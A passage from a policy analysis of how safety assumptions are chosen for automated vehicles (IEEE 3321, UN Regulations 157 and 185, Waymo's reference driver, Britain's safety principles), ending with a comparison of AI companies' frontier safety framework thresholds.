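After publishing the standard, the group invited proposals for further work, each backed by at least three members. It took up two, one of which became IEEE 3321-2024, a recommended practice for choosing values, which IEEE (2025) published in April 2025. Scott Schnelle of Waymo led the task force that wrote it, as IEEE (2024) reported.

IEEE 3321 sets out approaches to three tasks. Developers first identify which of the standard's situations and road users are relevant to a particular place. They then find reasonably foreseeable values for that context and update them as the situation changes. For example, a car might assume a low speed for a pedestrian who is chatting at a bus stop, and a higher one when the bus arrives. Finally, developers validate the values by analysing how the safety model behaves with them, given various performance objectives.

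This kind of validation differs from checking whether an assumption is accurate. A developer whose car slows down for everyone within 7 metres may conclude that an assumed running speed of 4.6 metres per second is too cautious and try 1.8 instead. Traffic would flow better, but the test would not show that pedestrians run more slowly than the developer had thought. The Census Bureau's committee chose an early epsilon in a similar way. It is sensible to choose a value by its consequences, as long as the objectives include the safety of people outside the car. An objective such as few collisions in replays of real traffic would also test the assumption itself. The published summary does not specify the objectives, so in practice the developer chooses them.

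The other project became an amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, under Qiming Zhao of the car-parts supplier Denso. It adds lane-change situations and more types of road user. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* gives the amendment's original scope and the group's plans to cover merging lanes and explain how to combine simple situations into complex ones. The group had hoped to finish in early 2024, but the draft dates from June 2025. IEEE (2026) put the approved 26-page draft on sale in March 2026, and the group planned to reissue it as a formal addendum that summer.

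Members had also proposed work on how automated vehicles should respond under the assumptions. Neither project took this up, and the amendment's original scope explicitly excluded prescribing how an automated vehicle should behave. The group has therefore kept to the 2020 compromise, extending the list of assumptions without returning to a model of safe driving.

### Agreement without numbers

A standards committee has good reasons to agree on the form of the assumptions and leave the values to others. The right limits differ between ice and dry road, and between a motorway and a street full of children, so no committee could write them all down. A shared list still exposes omissions, because a developer who has never considered a pedestrian hidden behind a bus does not conform, whatever driving model the company uses. A regulator can also use the list to ask every company the same questions.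 A committee of companies has no authority to decide how much risk pedestrians should bear, and it has an interest in choosing values that its members' cars can already meet.

But the group settled only the easier question of which quantities to consider. Engineers hardly needed persuading that the braking of the car in front matters, since both RSS and Nvidia's model already had a limit on it. They disagreed about how high the limit should be, which Weast said industry and government had to decide together. A developer can consider every quantity on the list and still choose a pedestrian speed of 1.5 metres per second, while a competitor chooses 4.6. In its overview, IEEE promotes the standard as the only one to provide "a framework for acceptable risk", but the framework does not specify what level of risk is acceptable.

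This division of work succeeds only if someone independent of the developer chooses the values or at least examines them. Salem and colleagues' phrase "regulators or manufacturers" covers two very different arrangements. In January 2022 the group could find only two such assumptions in any regulation, one in UN rules and one in German rules, both about braking. Each company had to choose nearly everything else on the list, including how fast a pedestrian may run. The standard's published scope does not oblige companies to disclose what they chose. A duty to publish each value and the evidence for it would have let pedestrians and regulators see what developers had assumed, while leaving developers free to choose.

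## Driver reaction times written into regulation, 2020 to 2022

While the IEEE group was listing quantities without assigning them values, governments were negotiating values at the United Nations. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems (ALKS), which steer, accelerate and brake a car within its lane for long periods without help from the driver. They may operate only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and the two directions of traffic are physically separated. They must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The original text, in force from January 2021 and reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, used a "competent and careful human driver" as the standard for situations without a more specific rule. Regulators therefore had to decide how fast such a driver reacts.

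In Mobileye's formula, a longer response time is the cautious choice because it makes the car leave a larger gap. In the UN regulation, a longer response time for the imaginary human driver makes the standard less strict, because more crashes count as unpreventable and the automated car has to avoid fewer.

### A careful driver in numbers

An annex to the regulation describes the careful driver as a simple model, which came from Japanese experts. When a car in the next lane starts to move across, the model driver behaves as follows:

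1. The driver ignores the other car while its centre stays within 0.375 metres of the middle of its lane, because cars normally wander that much.
2. Once the car leaves this zone, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the driver can start to brake.
4. The driver then brakes only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the difference in speed, is less than 2 seconds.
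5. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

Engineers simulate this driver in a given situation. If the driver avoids a crash, the crash counts as preventable and the automated car has to avoid it too. If not, the automated car only has to make the crash less severe. The annex applies the same method when the car in front brakes suddenly, or swerves out of the lane and reveals a stationary vehicle. The model driver never steers to avoid a crash.

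### Which cut-ins a car must avoid

The main text has a separate rule for cut-ins. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision (TTC) satisfies

*TTC > v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s*

where *v_rel* is how much faster the automated car is travelling than the other car. Engineers measure the TTC when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then, and if that car keeps a constant forward speed. A driver who cuts in and then brakes is outside the rule.

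Suppose the automated car is 10 metres per second faster than the other car. The threshold is then 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres. The formula describes a car that waits 0.35 seconds, gaining 3.5 metres on the other car, and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, gaining another 8.3 metres before the speeds are equal. This rule requires the automated car to avoid the collision if the gap is 12 metres, but not if it is 11 metres.

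The rule and the model driver sometimes differ on which crashes are preventable. Suppose the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the other car measures 1.9 metres across its tyres. If that car moves sideways at 1 metre per second, the model driver starts to brake about 0.4 seconds after the tyre reaches the measuring point, and needs a gap of almost 14 metres there. The rule is stricter, requiring the automated car to cope with a gap of 12 metres. If the other car moves sideways at half that speed, the model driver is already braking when the tyre reaches the measuring point and can manage with 6.5 metres, which makes the model much stricter than the rule.

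### Where the values came from

Much of the approach came from Japan. SIP-adus, a government research programme on automated driving, tested how well people in a driving simulator coped with cut-ins. It used three cut-in timings, with a speed difference of 30 kilometres per hour. The other car took 3.4 seconds to move 3.5 metres sideways, an average of about 1 metre per second. The SAKURA Project (2021), also in Japan, used traffic recordings to estimate how often different combinations of speed and distance occur.

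The regulation does not explain how such data led to 0.4 or 0.75 seconds. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, note that it gives neither sources nor reasons for the model's values. For some background, they refer readers to *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver 3.0* (2022), a guide by the Japanese carmakers' association, JAMA. Employees of Toyota, Honda and Nissan led the committee behind it. JAMA published the guide's first version in October 2020, about six months after the draft regulation had gone forward for adoption.

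The documents from the negotiations are easier to trace than those of the IEEE group. GlobalAutoRegs' online index, *UN Regulation No. 157*, lists 118 of them for 2020. On 21 January the carmakers' association, OICA, and the parts suppliers' association, CLEPA, commented on the proposed limits on deceleration. Two days later Japan proposed thresholds for the cut-in tests. In February Germany submitted a paper on the reasons for the cut-in requirements, and OICA submitted one on when a car should have to avoid a cut-in.

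The terms of the cut-in formula were still open when the UN working party on automated vehicles met on 10 February. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the secretary revised the draft twice that week to help the delegates agree. Japan presented the scenarios based on its model driver at the same meeting, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* (2020) records that two delegations had reservations. The Russian expert wanted the working party to clarify how the scenarios related to the requirements in the main text, and the European Commission's expert wanted the values in the scenarios to match those in the main text. The values still differ, as the calculation for a 10-metre-per-second cut-in shows.

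The two industry associations submitted about a fifth of the documents listed for 2020, including further proposals in March to clarify the rules on cut-ins and pedestrians. Governments, research institutes and vehicle inspectors submitted others. No group representing road users appears among the named authors, so as far as the index shows, only governments spoke for the people in the other cars. The industry's contributions do not prove that it obtained lenient values. Carmakers know how quickly sensors and brakes respond, and a rule that no car could meet would have kept every automated car off the road.

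### Higher speeds and another model driver

The original regulation limited these systems to 60 kilometres per hour, so they were useful mainly in traffic jams. In September 2020 Germany proposed raising the limit to 130. Ten other countries and the European Commission were "rather supportive", according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the change in June 2022, together with rules for changing lanes, and it took effect in January 2023.

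The amended annex includes a second model driver, the Fuzzy Safety Model from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which brakes in proportion to the danger. Mattas and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, compared it with two models already in the regulation and with Mobileye's rules. They criticised these alternatives because the driver in them either does nothing or brakes fully, whereas a defensive driver sees a risk developing and slows down gently.

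The fuzzy model calculates how much room the driver needs by a formula close to Mobileye's:

*uτ + u²/(2b) − u_o²/(2b_o)*

Here *u* and *u_o* are the speeds of the driver's car and the other car, *τ* is a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, and *b_o* is the hardest the other car may brake, which the regulation sets at 7 metres per second squared. The model uses the formula twice, with *b* = 4 for comfortable braking and *b* = 6 for the hardest braking, and adds a margin of a few metres. If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, the driver does not react to a gap of more than about 75 metres. The driver brakes at 4 metres per second squared if the gap is below about 35 metres, and more gently if it is between these limits, for example at 2 when the gap is 55 metres. A further calculation increases the braking to as much as 6 if a collision is imminent.

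In July 2021, during negotiations on the amendment, the industry associations submitted papers titled *Concerns with proposed ALKS performance model* and *ALKS feasible decelerations*, which GlobalAutoRegs lists. The final text keeps both model drivers and describes them as guidance. It does not specify which takes precedence when a crash is preventable for one driver but not the other.

The lane-change rules contain another assumption about human drivers. Before pulling out, the automated car must allow for a vehicle just beyond the range of its rear sensors, travelling at 30 kilometres per hour over the speed limit or at 160, whichever is slower. It must leave enough room that the driver behind, after a delay of 0.4 seconds, never has to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared. An automated car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour where the limit is 130 needs about 81 metres of clear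 lane behind it. Regulators thus chose to protect people who speed, but only up to a limit that excludes a car travelling at 200, which is legal on parts of the German motorway network.

### How hard the car in front may brake

German rules let developers assume that vehicles ahead decelerate at no more than 10 metres per second squared, according to IEEE's overview of January 2022. The IEEE group counted a UN rule alongside the German one, under which braking above 5 metres per second squared is an emergency manoeuvre. That threshold classifies the automated car's own braking, so it hardly limits what other vehicles may do.

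The group also overlooked some assumptions in the UN regulation. The cut-in rule assumes that the other car keeps its speed. Another UN rule requires the automated car, at up to 60 kilometres per hour, to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 kilometres per hour. That is 1.4 metres per second, slightly below the average walking speed at a crosswalk in the IEEE group's own review. The figure may be low because pedestrians are not supposed to be on these roads, but someone who has left a broken-down car could well be running.

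At speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour, the UN regulation directly sets the gap to the car in front, which mostly avoids the need to choose a braking limit. At 60, the gap must be at least 26.7 metres, and the automated car must avoid a collision even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can. This is achievable, since a car that reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared would need about 25 metres behind the Porsche, which had the best brakes of the six cars on Weast's list.

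Above 60 kilometres per hour, the regulation leaves the minimum gap to each country's traffic rules. The assumed limit matters more at these speeds because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The table shows the gap the same automated car would need at 130 kilometres per hour.

| Hardest braking assumed for the car in front | Where the figure comes from | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² | Fuzzy model in the UN regulation | 43 m |
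| 9.8 m/s² | Sudden-braking scenario for the Japanese model | 69 m |
| 10 m/s² | German rule | 71 m |
| 12.57 m/s² | Porsche on Weast's list | 84 m |

The UN's figure of 7 is lower than the braking rate of every car on that list. It may fairly describe what careful drivers expect, since few have seen a car ahead brake at its limit, but it would be unsafe as a bound for a proof. The German figure covers most hard braking without requiring developers to allow for sports cars.

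### The models against real drivers

Mattas and colleagues tested the models on drone recordings of ordinary motorway traffic in Germany. In many cases the fuzzy model braked for a car in the next lane that never crossed the lane marking. Such traffic is rarely dangerous, so the recordings could not show how the models would handle an emergency.

Olleja and colleagues instead chose emergencies from a US study in which more than 3,000 volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and radar for up to three years. A search of the study's database for dangerous cut-ins found 685 events. Researchers on an earlier project had reviewed 209 of these and kept 51, leaving out drivers who were distracted or who steered to avoid the other car. Olleja and colleagues dropped another 13, mostly because the video was too poor, which left 38 near-crashes.

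They reconstructed the movements of both cars from the video, then removed the human driver's braking, so the driver's car continued at a constant speed until a model took over. The other car always followed its original path. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a collision.

| | Human drivers | Japanese model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median start of braking, compared with the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
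| Events in which the model braked later than the human | – | 27 of 34 | 10 of 38 |
| Braked while the other car was still fully in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Collisions | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The Japanese model did not brake at all in four events, none of which ended in a collision. In its three collisions, the other car was moving sideways quickly. The model has a fixed reaction time and uses only the other car's position, so it reacts no faster to a sudden swerve than to a slow drift, although a human driver can see that the swerve is more urgent. A simulator experiment with a single sideways speed could not have revealed this weakness.

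The fuzzy model has the opposite problem. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human did, and once it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues say this could make the legal standard too strict. If a car sways slightly towards the neighbouring lane and swerves into it a second or two later, the model may avoid a crash because it had already slowed at the first movement. The crash would then count as preventable, although a careful human would have had no reason to brake so early.

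They conclude that the Japanese model is not a competent and careful driver and that the fuzzy model seems overly careful. The case against the Japanese model needs some qualification because the sample contains only near-crashes, in which the human by definition avoided a collision. An attentive but slightly slower driver who crashed could not appear in the sample. A realistic model of careful drivers might also crash occasionally in 38 such events. But the volunteers were not selected for skill, and a standard for careful drivers should demand at least what they managed. Selection also explains the three collisions more easily than the typical half-second delay, which closes the gap by 5 metres at a speed difference of 10 metres per second.

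The two errors also have unequal consequences. If the standard is too strict, manufacturers spend more and automated cars may brake unnecessarily, which annoys passengers and can surprise the driver behind. If it is too lenient, regulators may approve a car that hits people an ordinary driver would have avoided.

### Merits and faults of a number in law

The UN cut-in rule, unlike IEEE 2846, sets numbers that apply to every manufacturer, so every car has to cope with the same gap at the same speed. An inspector can stage a cut-in with a 12-metre gap on a test track and see whether the car stops in time, without having to trust the manufacturer's account of its software. Having two unranked model drivers weakens this advantage, because manufacturers could rely on different ones.

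Outsiders can also check a published number. Olleja and colleagues could test both model drivers because the regulation gives their values and open-source versions of the software exist. But they published the test in 2025, four years after the regulation took effect, and they found no earlier test of the models on crashes or near-crashes. The US recordings had been available to researchers since at least 2016, so the regulators, like Boeing, could have tested their assumption before people's safety depended on it.

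The values also rest on narrow evidence, since data from Japanese drivers in simulators and from Japanese traffic informed a standard that applies in countries from Norway to Australia. *Comparison of Japanese and German data for internationally harmonized automated driving safety* (2022) starts from the expectation that traffic differs between countries and examines which parts of a standard should be the same everywhere. A single number for all countries makes approval simpler, but it may misjudge which crashes a careful driver could prevent in places where drivers cut in faster than they do in Japan.

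Correcting a number in a regulation is slow. Germany's proposal for higher speeds took more than two years to take effect, even though most delegations that spoke had supported it from the start. A company that learns its own assumption is wrong can change the software within weeks. The delay has some value because it prevents a manufacturer from quietly relaxing a limit that its cars fail to meet, but it can also leave a known error in force for years.

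A threshold also gives manufacturers a target. At a speed difference of 10 metres per second, a company gains nothing under the cut-in rule by improving its car to cope with a gap of 11 metres instead of 12. The regulation partly guards against this with a general duty, much like Mobileye's fifth rule, to avoid any collision the car can safely avoid without causing another. Under the regulation, automated cars are also expected to prevent some crashes that humans could not. But the general duty has no number attached, so it would be much harder for an inspector to enforce than the threshold.

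Without an official reference driver, companies would have to build their own, as some already do. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) introduces one who is never impaired and always watches the source of danger. Such a driver could be more demanding than the Japanese model, and Waymo can revise it as better data become available. But Waymo would then be setting the standard for judging its own cars. The UN could have left that choice with regulators and still corrected its mistakes sooner by requiring that any model driver be tested against recorded near-crashes before adoption and every few years afterward.

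## From fixed numbers to manufacturers' evidence, 2022 to 2026

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted worldwide rules for automated driving systems, which do all the driving while they are active. Regulation 157 gives every lane-keeping car the same cut-in formula and offers two model drivers with fixed reaction times. The new rules contain no equivalent numbers. Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of cars in service than on strict tests with a pass mark. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reproduces the session reports that record this explanation.

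A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. HORIBA MIRA (2023), an engineering company, describes what a safety case for an automated vehicle should contain. The manufacturer supplies evidence about the vehicle and its operation, the analysis and testing of its safety, and how the manufacturer manages safety. It must also argue that this evidence, taken together, is enough to show the vehicle is acceptably safe.

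Fixed numbers suit a narrow task. Regulation 157 covers roads without pedestrians, where most dangers come from cars that brake or change lanes. A driverless taxi also meets cyclists, roadworks and police officers. A British proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs notes that police instructions may come as a siren, a written sign or a message on a light bar. Nobody could write a threshold for every encounter. In 2022 the European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles kept performance requirements and tests, but added documents in which the manufacturer shows that its system is free of unreasonable risk.

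### One approach, two legal instruments

The forum adopted two documents because its members work under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, in which an authority in one country approves a type of car and the other parties accept that approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

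Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties do so, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027. The June vote established the global regulation under the 1998 agreement, but it binds no manufacturer until a country writes it into national law. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each party to that agreement is expected to start this process and to explain in writing if it decides not to incorporate the regulation.

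In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley says the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. Federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and "unreasonable risk" is hard to define that way. China's delegate, by contrast, told the UN working party in January that China's national regulation would build on the draft and add more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Numbers that the international text leaves out could therefore return in national rules, with different values in each country.

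### Drafters and objectors

The drafting took two years, after about a decade of preparation, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan jointly led the drafting, according to Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Chinese article whose headline credits China.

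The carmakers' and parts suppliers' associations, OICA and CLEPA, submitted proposals again, as did SAE International, an engineering association that writes standards for the car industry. Unlike in the 2020 negotiations, the named authors also included a road safety group, the European Transport Safety Council, which joined several governments in two proposals in the spring of 2026. Both proposals concerned the person in the driver's seat rather than people outside the car, and addressed questions such as where that person should be looking before taking over.

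The session reports contain more congratulation than dispute, but they record one disagreement over the definition of "other road user". Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the interests of animals, asked the working party to include animals in it. The experts noted that the draft already listed animal behaviours as specifically as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some asked whether including animals would require a car to respond to insects. The experts postponed the question until July.

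American organisations disagreed more openly about the approach when NHTSA asked for comments. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, wanted clear and objective requirements and a safety case that fits the US system. AAMVA (2026), the association of state officials who license drivers and register vehicles, preferred performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones. Carmakers certify their own cars, and no authority confirms in advance that they have met a requirement, so they need wording strict enough to judge this themselves.

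### What counts as unreasonable

The manufacturer has to show that any remaining risk is below the threshold of "unreasonable risk", for which the rules give no figure. Sidley's summary of the draft quotes several general requirements, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". If a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to make it less severe. The system must also be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

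The rules partly settle the form of the assumptions about other road users. The manufacturer must describe the conditions in which the car will operate, including the road users and traffic it will meet. An annex lists kinds of behaviour to consider. The European Commission proposed guidance under which tests should capture a "sufficiently broad range" of real behaviour in those conditions. But the rules set no values for how fast a pedestrian may run, how hard the car in front may brake or how long a careful driver takes to react. A manufacturer could find such values with the method in IEEE 3321 or its own method.

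At least one number remains, a deceleration threshold of 4 metres per second squared, which late amendments confirmed in an annex table. It is listed next to a reference to the car's fallback, the manoeuvre that brings it to a safer state when it cannot continue. The threshold appears to concern the automated car's own braking, not that of other road users.

The word "cause" also needs interpretation, as it did in Mobileye's rules. SAE proposed that a manufacturer analyse the root cause of any collision during testing. If its system played a part, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it had dealt with the factors involved. Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, would stop listing a collision as an example of a failure to meet the requirements, because some collisions, such as those with people who appear suddenly, are unavoidable. That is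 true, but whether a collision was avoidable depends on how fast the car should have expected people to appear, so a manufacturer that assumed slow pedestrians will find more of its collisions unavoidable.

### A careful driver of the manufacturer's choosing

Under guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, manufacturers should explain how they determine the safety level of a competent and careful driver, allowing for national differences. They may compare the car with a reference driver, assess its behaviour in another way, or combine methods, and "no single approach is presumed better". Britain had proposed wording in May 2026 that named the first two approaches.

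A small difference between reference drivers can decide whether a car passes. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 30 metres ahead of a car that is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour (13.9 metres per second) and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. One manufacturer's reference driver reacts in 1 second and another's in 1.5 seconds.

| Reference driver's response time | Distance needed to stop | Result at 30 m |
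|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 26 m | Stops in time |
| 1.5 s | 33 m | Hits the pedestrian at about 24 km/h |

An automated car that needs 32 metres to stop does worse than the first driver and better than the second. Either response time is defensible for an attentive person, depending on how obvious it was that the pedestrian was about to cross. The Japanese model driver in Regulation 157 takes 1.15 seconds to judge the risk and start braking. That figure had faults, but a manufacturer could not replace it with a longer one.

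### Waymo's attentive driver

The reference driver in Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety*, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), has no fixed reaction time. Waymo's researchers assume that drivers expect others to behave in a certain way, for example that a car waiting in a side road will stay there. As that car creeps forward, the evidence against the expectation grows, and the driver responds once it is strong enough. To quantify this, the researchers examined recordings of real crashes and near-crashes and marked when the first sign of conflict appeared, when the conflict had become plain, and when the driver responded. Drivers took longer to respond when the evidence built up slowly. The model therefore predicts a quick response to a sudden swerve and a later one to a gradual drift, measured from the first sign. Olleja and colleagues found that the Japanese model lacks this distinction.

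Waymo then simulated reconstructed fatal crashes, with either NIEON or its own driving software in place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. NIEON prevented 62.5 per cent of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent, compared with 75 per cent and 93 per cent for Waymo's software.

Fatal crashes make an attentive driver look better by comparison, because in many of them the real driver was slow or looking elsewhere. The near-crashes that Olleja and colleagues used had the opposite bias, because every human driver in them had avoided a crash. The comparison between NIEON and Waymo's software is fairer because both were tested on the same crashes, but the difference is one crash in eight. A modest change to NIEON's response times could narrow or widen it.

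Waymo chose a demanding benchmark, explained how it worked and published the result, so outsiders can challenge the choice. The guidance would not stop a less careful company from building an easier one. Waymo also chose the crashes, the response model and the measure of success.

### Britain's statement of safety principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and requires a minister to interpret that standard in a statement of safety principles. British courts have long judged human drivers by a similar phrase, but they do so after the driving has happened and on the facts of a particular case, whereas the statement has to guide decisions about whole fleets in advance.

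In June 2025 the government first asked for evidence on how a statement of safety principles for automated vehicles could be used, described and measured. On 17 June 2026 the minister announced a consultation on a draft (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). The draft contains ten principles, and the consultation was to close on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), invited responses from any member of the public, with or without technical expertise. The government also published research in which members of the public deliberated about safety and "careful and competent" driving, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

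According to the minister's letter to a parliamentary committee, summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026), the statement will guide decisions to authorise vehicles and a yearly evaluation of how fleets perform. The government expects the full framework to be ready by late 2027.

Under this arrangement, a minister who answers to Parliament and has at least consulted the public decides what "careful" means. But engineers cannot use a principle until someone turns it into numbers, such as a response time or a pedestrian speed. Unless the statement or later guidance supplies these numbers, companies will propose them and officials will have to decide whether the numbers fit the principles. Ministers would then have usefully settled what people want from an automated car, but not how much of it a particular car provides.

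### The auditor's part

Under Regulation 185, the national approval authority, or a technical service it appoints, assesses the manufacturer's evidence. The rules also require periodic independent audits, internal and external, of the company's safety management. Authorities judge whether simulations and other tests are suitable, and may ask for demonstrations or further tests. The global regulation refers to an "assessment" in at least one place where the draft mentioned an approval authority. This wording suits countries that do not approve cars before sale.

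A competent auditor can do more than a fixed threshold. An auditor who knew the research on reaction times could ask why a reference driver needs 1.5 seconds, request the recordings behind that figure and try the car against a faster pedestrian. Under guidance proposed by the European Commission, the scenarios an assessor chooses to confirm a manufacturer's claims may lie at or beyond the edge of the conditions the car is designed for. Manufacturers would find it harder to tune their cars to such tests than to a published 12-metre cut-in.

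A less competent auditor may check only that the right documents exist. Under part of the proposed guidance on safety management, the authority should verify that the company's safety policy sets out principles, recognises risks in general, describes who is responsible and shows commitment to safety. An auditor could confirm all this without examining any braking limit. The confirmatory tests may be simulations, and the laboratories need not be accredited to the international standard for testing laboratories.

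Boeing's four-second assumption shows why an auditor needs to know what evidence to ask for. A safety case could have presented the figure with official guidance to support it. To learn of the slower test pilot, an auditor would have had to ask for all simulator results that contradicted the assumption, and the company would have had to hand them over.

Under mutual recognition, countries accept approvals granted by one another, so the granting authority's judgement matters more. In January 2026 Switzerland's delegate asked whether a provision on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to authorities that receive another country's approval. Britain's delegate replied that it applied only to those that grant approvals. This spares small countries from having to assemble specialist teams, but their residents then depend on a foreign authority's judgement. A manufacturer also has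 some reason to apply where officials ask fewer questions. Regulation 157's fixed cut-in rule gives manufacturers less opportunity to benefit from doing so.

### What cars in service can reveal

After approval, manufacturers must continuously monitor and report their cars' performance, and each vehicle must store safety-relevant data (UN News, 2026). According to Sidley, manufacturers must also investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities, and use what they learn to refine their hazard analysis. If cars keep meeting pedestrians who run faster than the safety case assumes, the manufacturer should have to revise the assumption or defend it to the authority.

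How soon this happens depends on how rare the event is. If something has not happened in *n* kilometres of driving, one can be 95 per cent confident that it happens less than about three times in *n* kilometres. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day can support a claim of "less than once in a million kilometres" after 15 days without the event. A claim of "less than once in 100 million kilometres" would take more than four years, and any substantial change to the software would weaken the earlier evidence. Monitoring can quickly correct an assumption about ordinary behaviour, but a mistaken assumption about rare events may be discovered through a death.

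The reporting rules also focus on occurrences rather than assumptions. Suppose a safety case assumes that the car in front will brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared, but it actually brakes at 10. If the automated car has enough room, it stops safely and may have nothing to report, even though its sensors recorded evidence that the assumption is false. Recording more events also has drawbacks. OICA and CLEPA objected that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for storing detailed data from heavy vehicles over several months. Counting how often other road users exceed each assumed limit would take little storage and would test the assumptions directly.

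A report does not by itself oblige anyone to change a value. SAE proposed guidance under which a performance problem counts as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it is. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission and its research centre proposed basing decisions about what to address on an overall assessment of the consequences and of the impact of making a change. Both proposals make sense, since a hasty fix can introduce new faults. But they also give the manufacturer, which usually does the analysis first, considerable influence over whether its own assumption is kept.

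Governments can also revise the rules, though slowly. The working party submitted its guidance to the forum's November 2026 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document*. The drafting group planned to meet in The Hague from 7 December to discuss the safety case and monitoring provisions. It expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

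Japan has asked governments and companies whether the rules also work for end-to-end systems, in which a single trained model turns sensor data into driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, most respondents thought Regulation 185 was generally applicable, and they considered it important to be able to explain such a system's behaviour and trace the cause of a failure. End-to-end systems are harder to audit. A company that uses Mobileye's formula has to write down a limit on how hard the car in front will brake, and an auditor can ask where that limit came from. An end-to-end system may contain no such limit, because its assumptions about other drivers come from its training data. An auditor may be able to discover them only by testing how the system responds as the car in front brakes harder and harder.

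## Threat models chosen by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, mostly examine their own safety evidence, whereas an outside authority will examine a carmaker's under Regulation 185. The AI companies publish *frontier safety frameworks*, which describe the catastrophes a company wants to prevent, the people or machines that might cause them, and the protection it plans to apply. These frameworks contain no proofs, but a formal guarantee for such a model would need a list of attackers and a limit on acceptable risk, and for now the companies mostly choose these themselves.

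Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety policy in September 2023, and other companies followed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists nine companies whose policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

### From a harm to a safeguard

Most frameworks consist of conditional promises: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will have a certain protection in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from the company behind ChatGPT, builds its promise about biological and chemical weapons in four steps:

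1. The harm must be severe, which means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
2. The attacker is a novice with a basic technical background.
3. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives this novice meaningful help in making a known weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021.
4. OpenAI must then apply a set of security controls, and it must have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model.

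A higher threshold, "Critical", covers models that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new agent, or that could carry out the whole engineering process without people. OpenAI promised to halt development at that threshold until it had specified good enough safeguards.

Companies can set quite different thresholds for the same capability. All three leading developers have one for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it is a superhuman researcher, or if for several months it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, or at models that could replace all the company's researchers at no more than five times the cost. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its highest threshold at a model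 that can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost. AI that tripled the pace of progress would cross Anthropic's threshold but not, on speed alone, OpenAI's.

Anthropic revised its threshold in April 2026 and again in July. In the July version, it clarified that a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would be far slower without them. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had needed more subjective judgement than it would like to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version.

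None of the three frameworks states what probability of catastrophe is acceptable. OpenAI wants safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Google DeepMind wants an "acceptable level", and Anthropic wants a "strong argument". A proved bound on risk would have to be compared with such a number, and proposals for societal risk curves are attempts to supply one.

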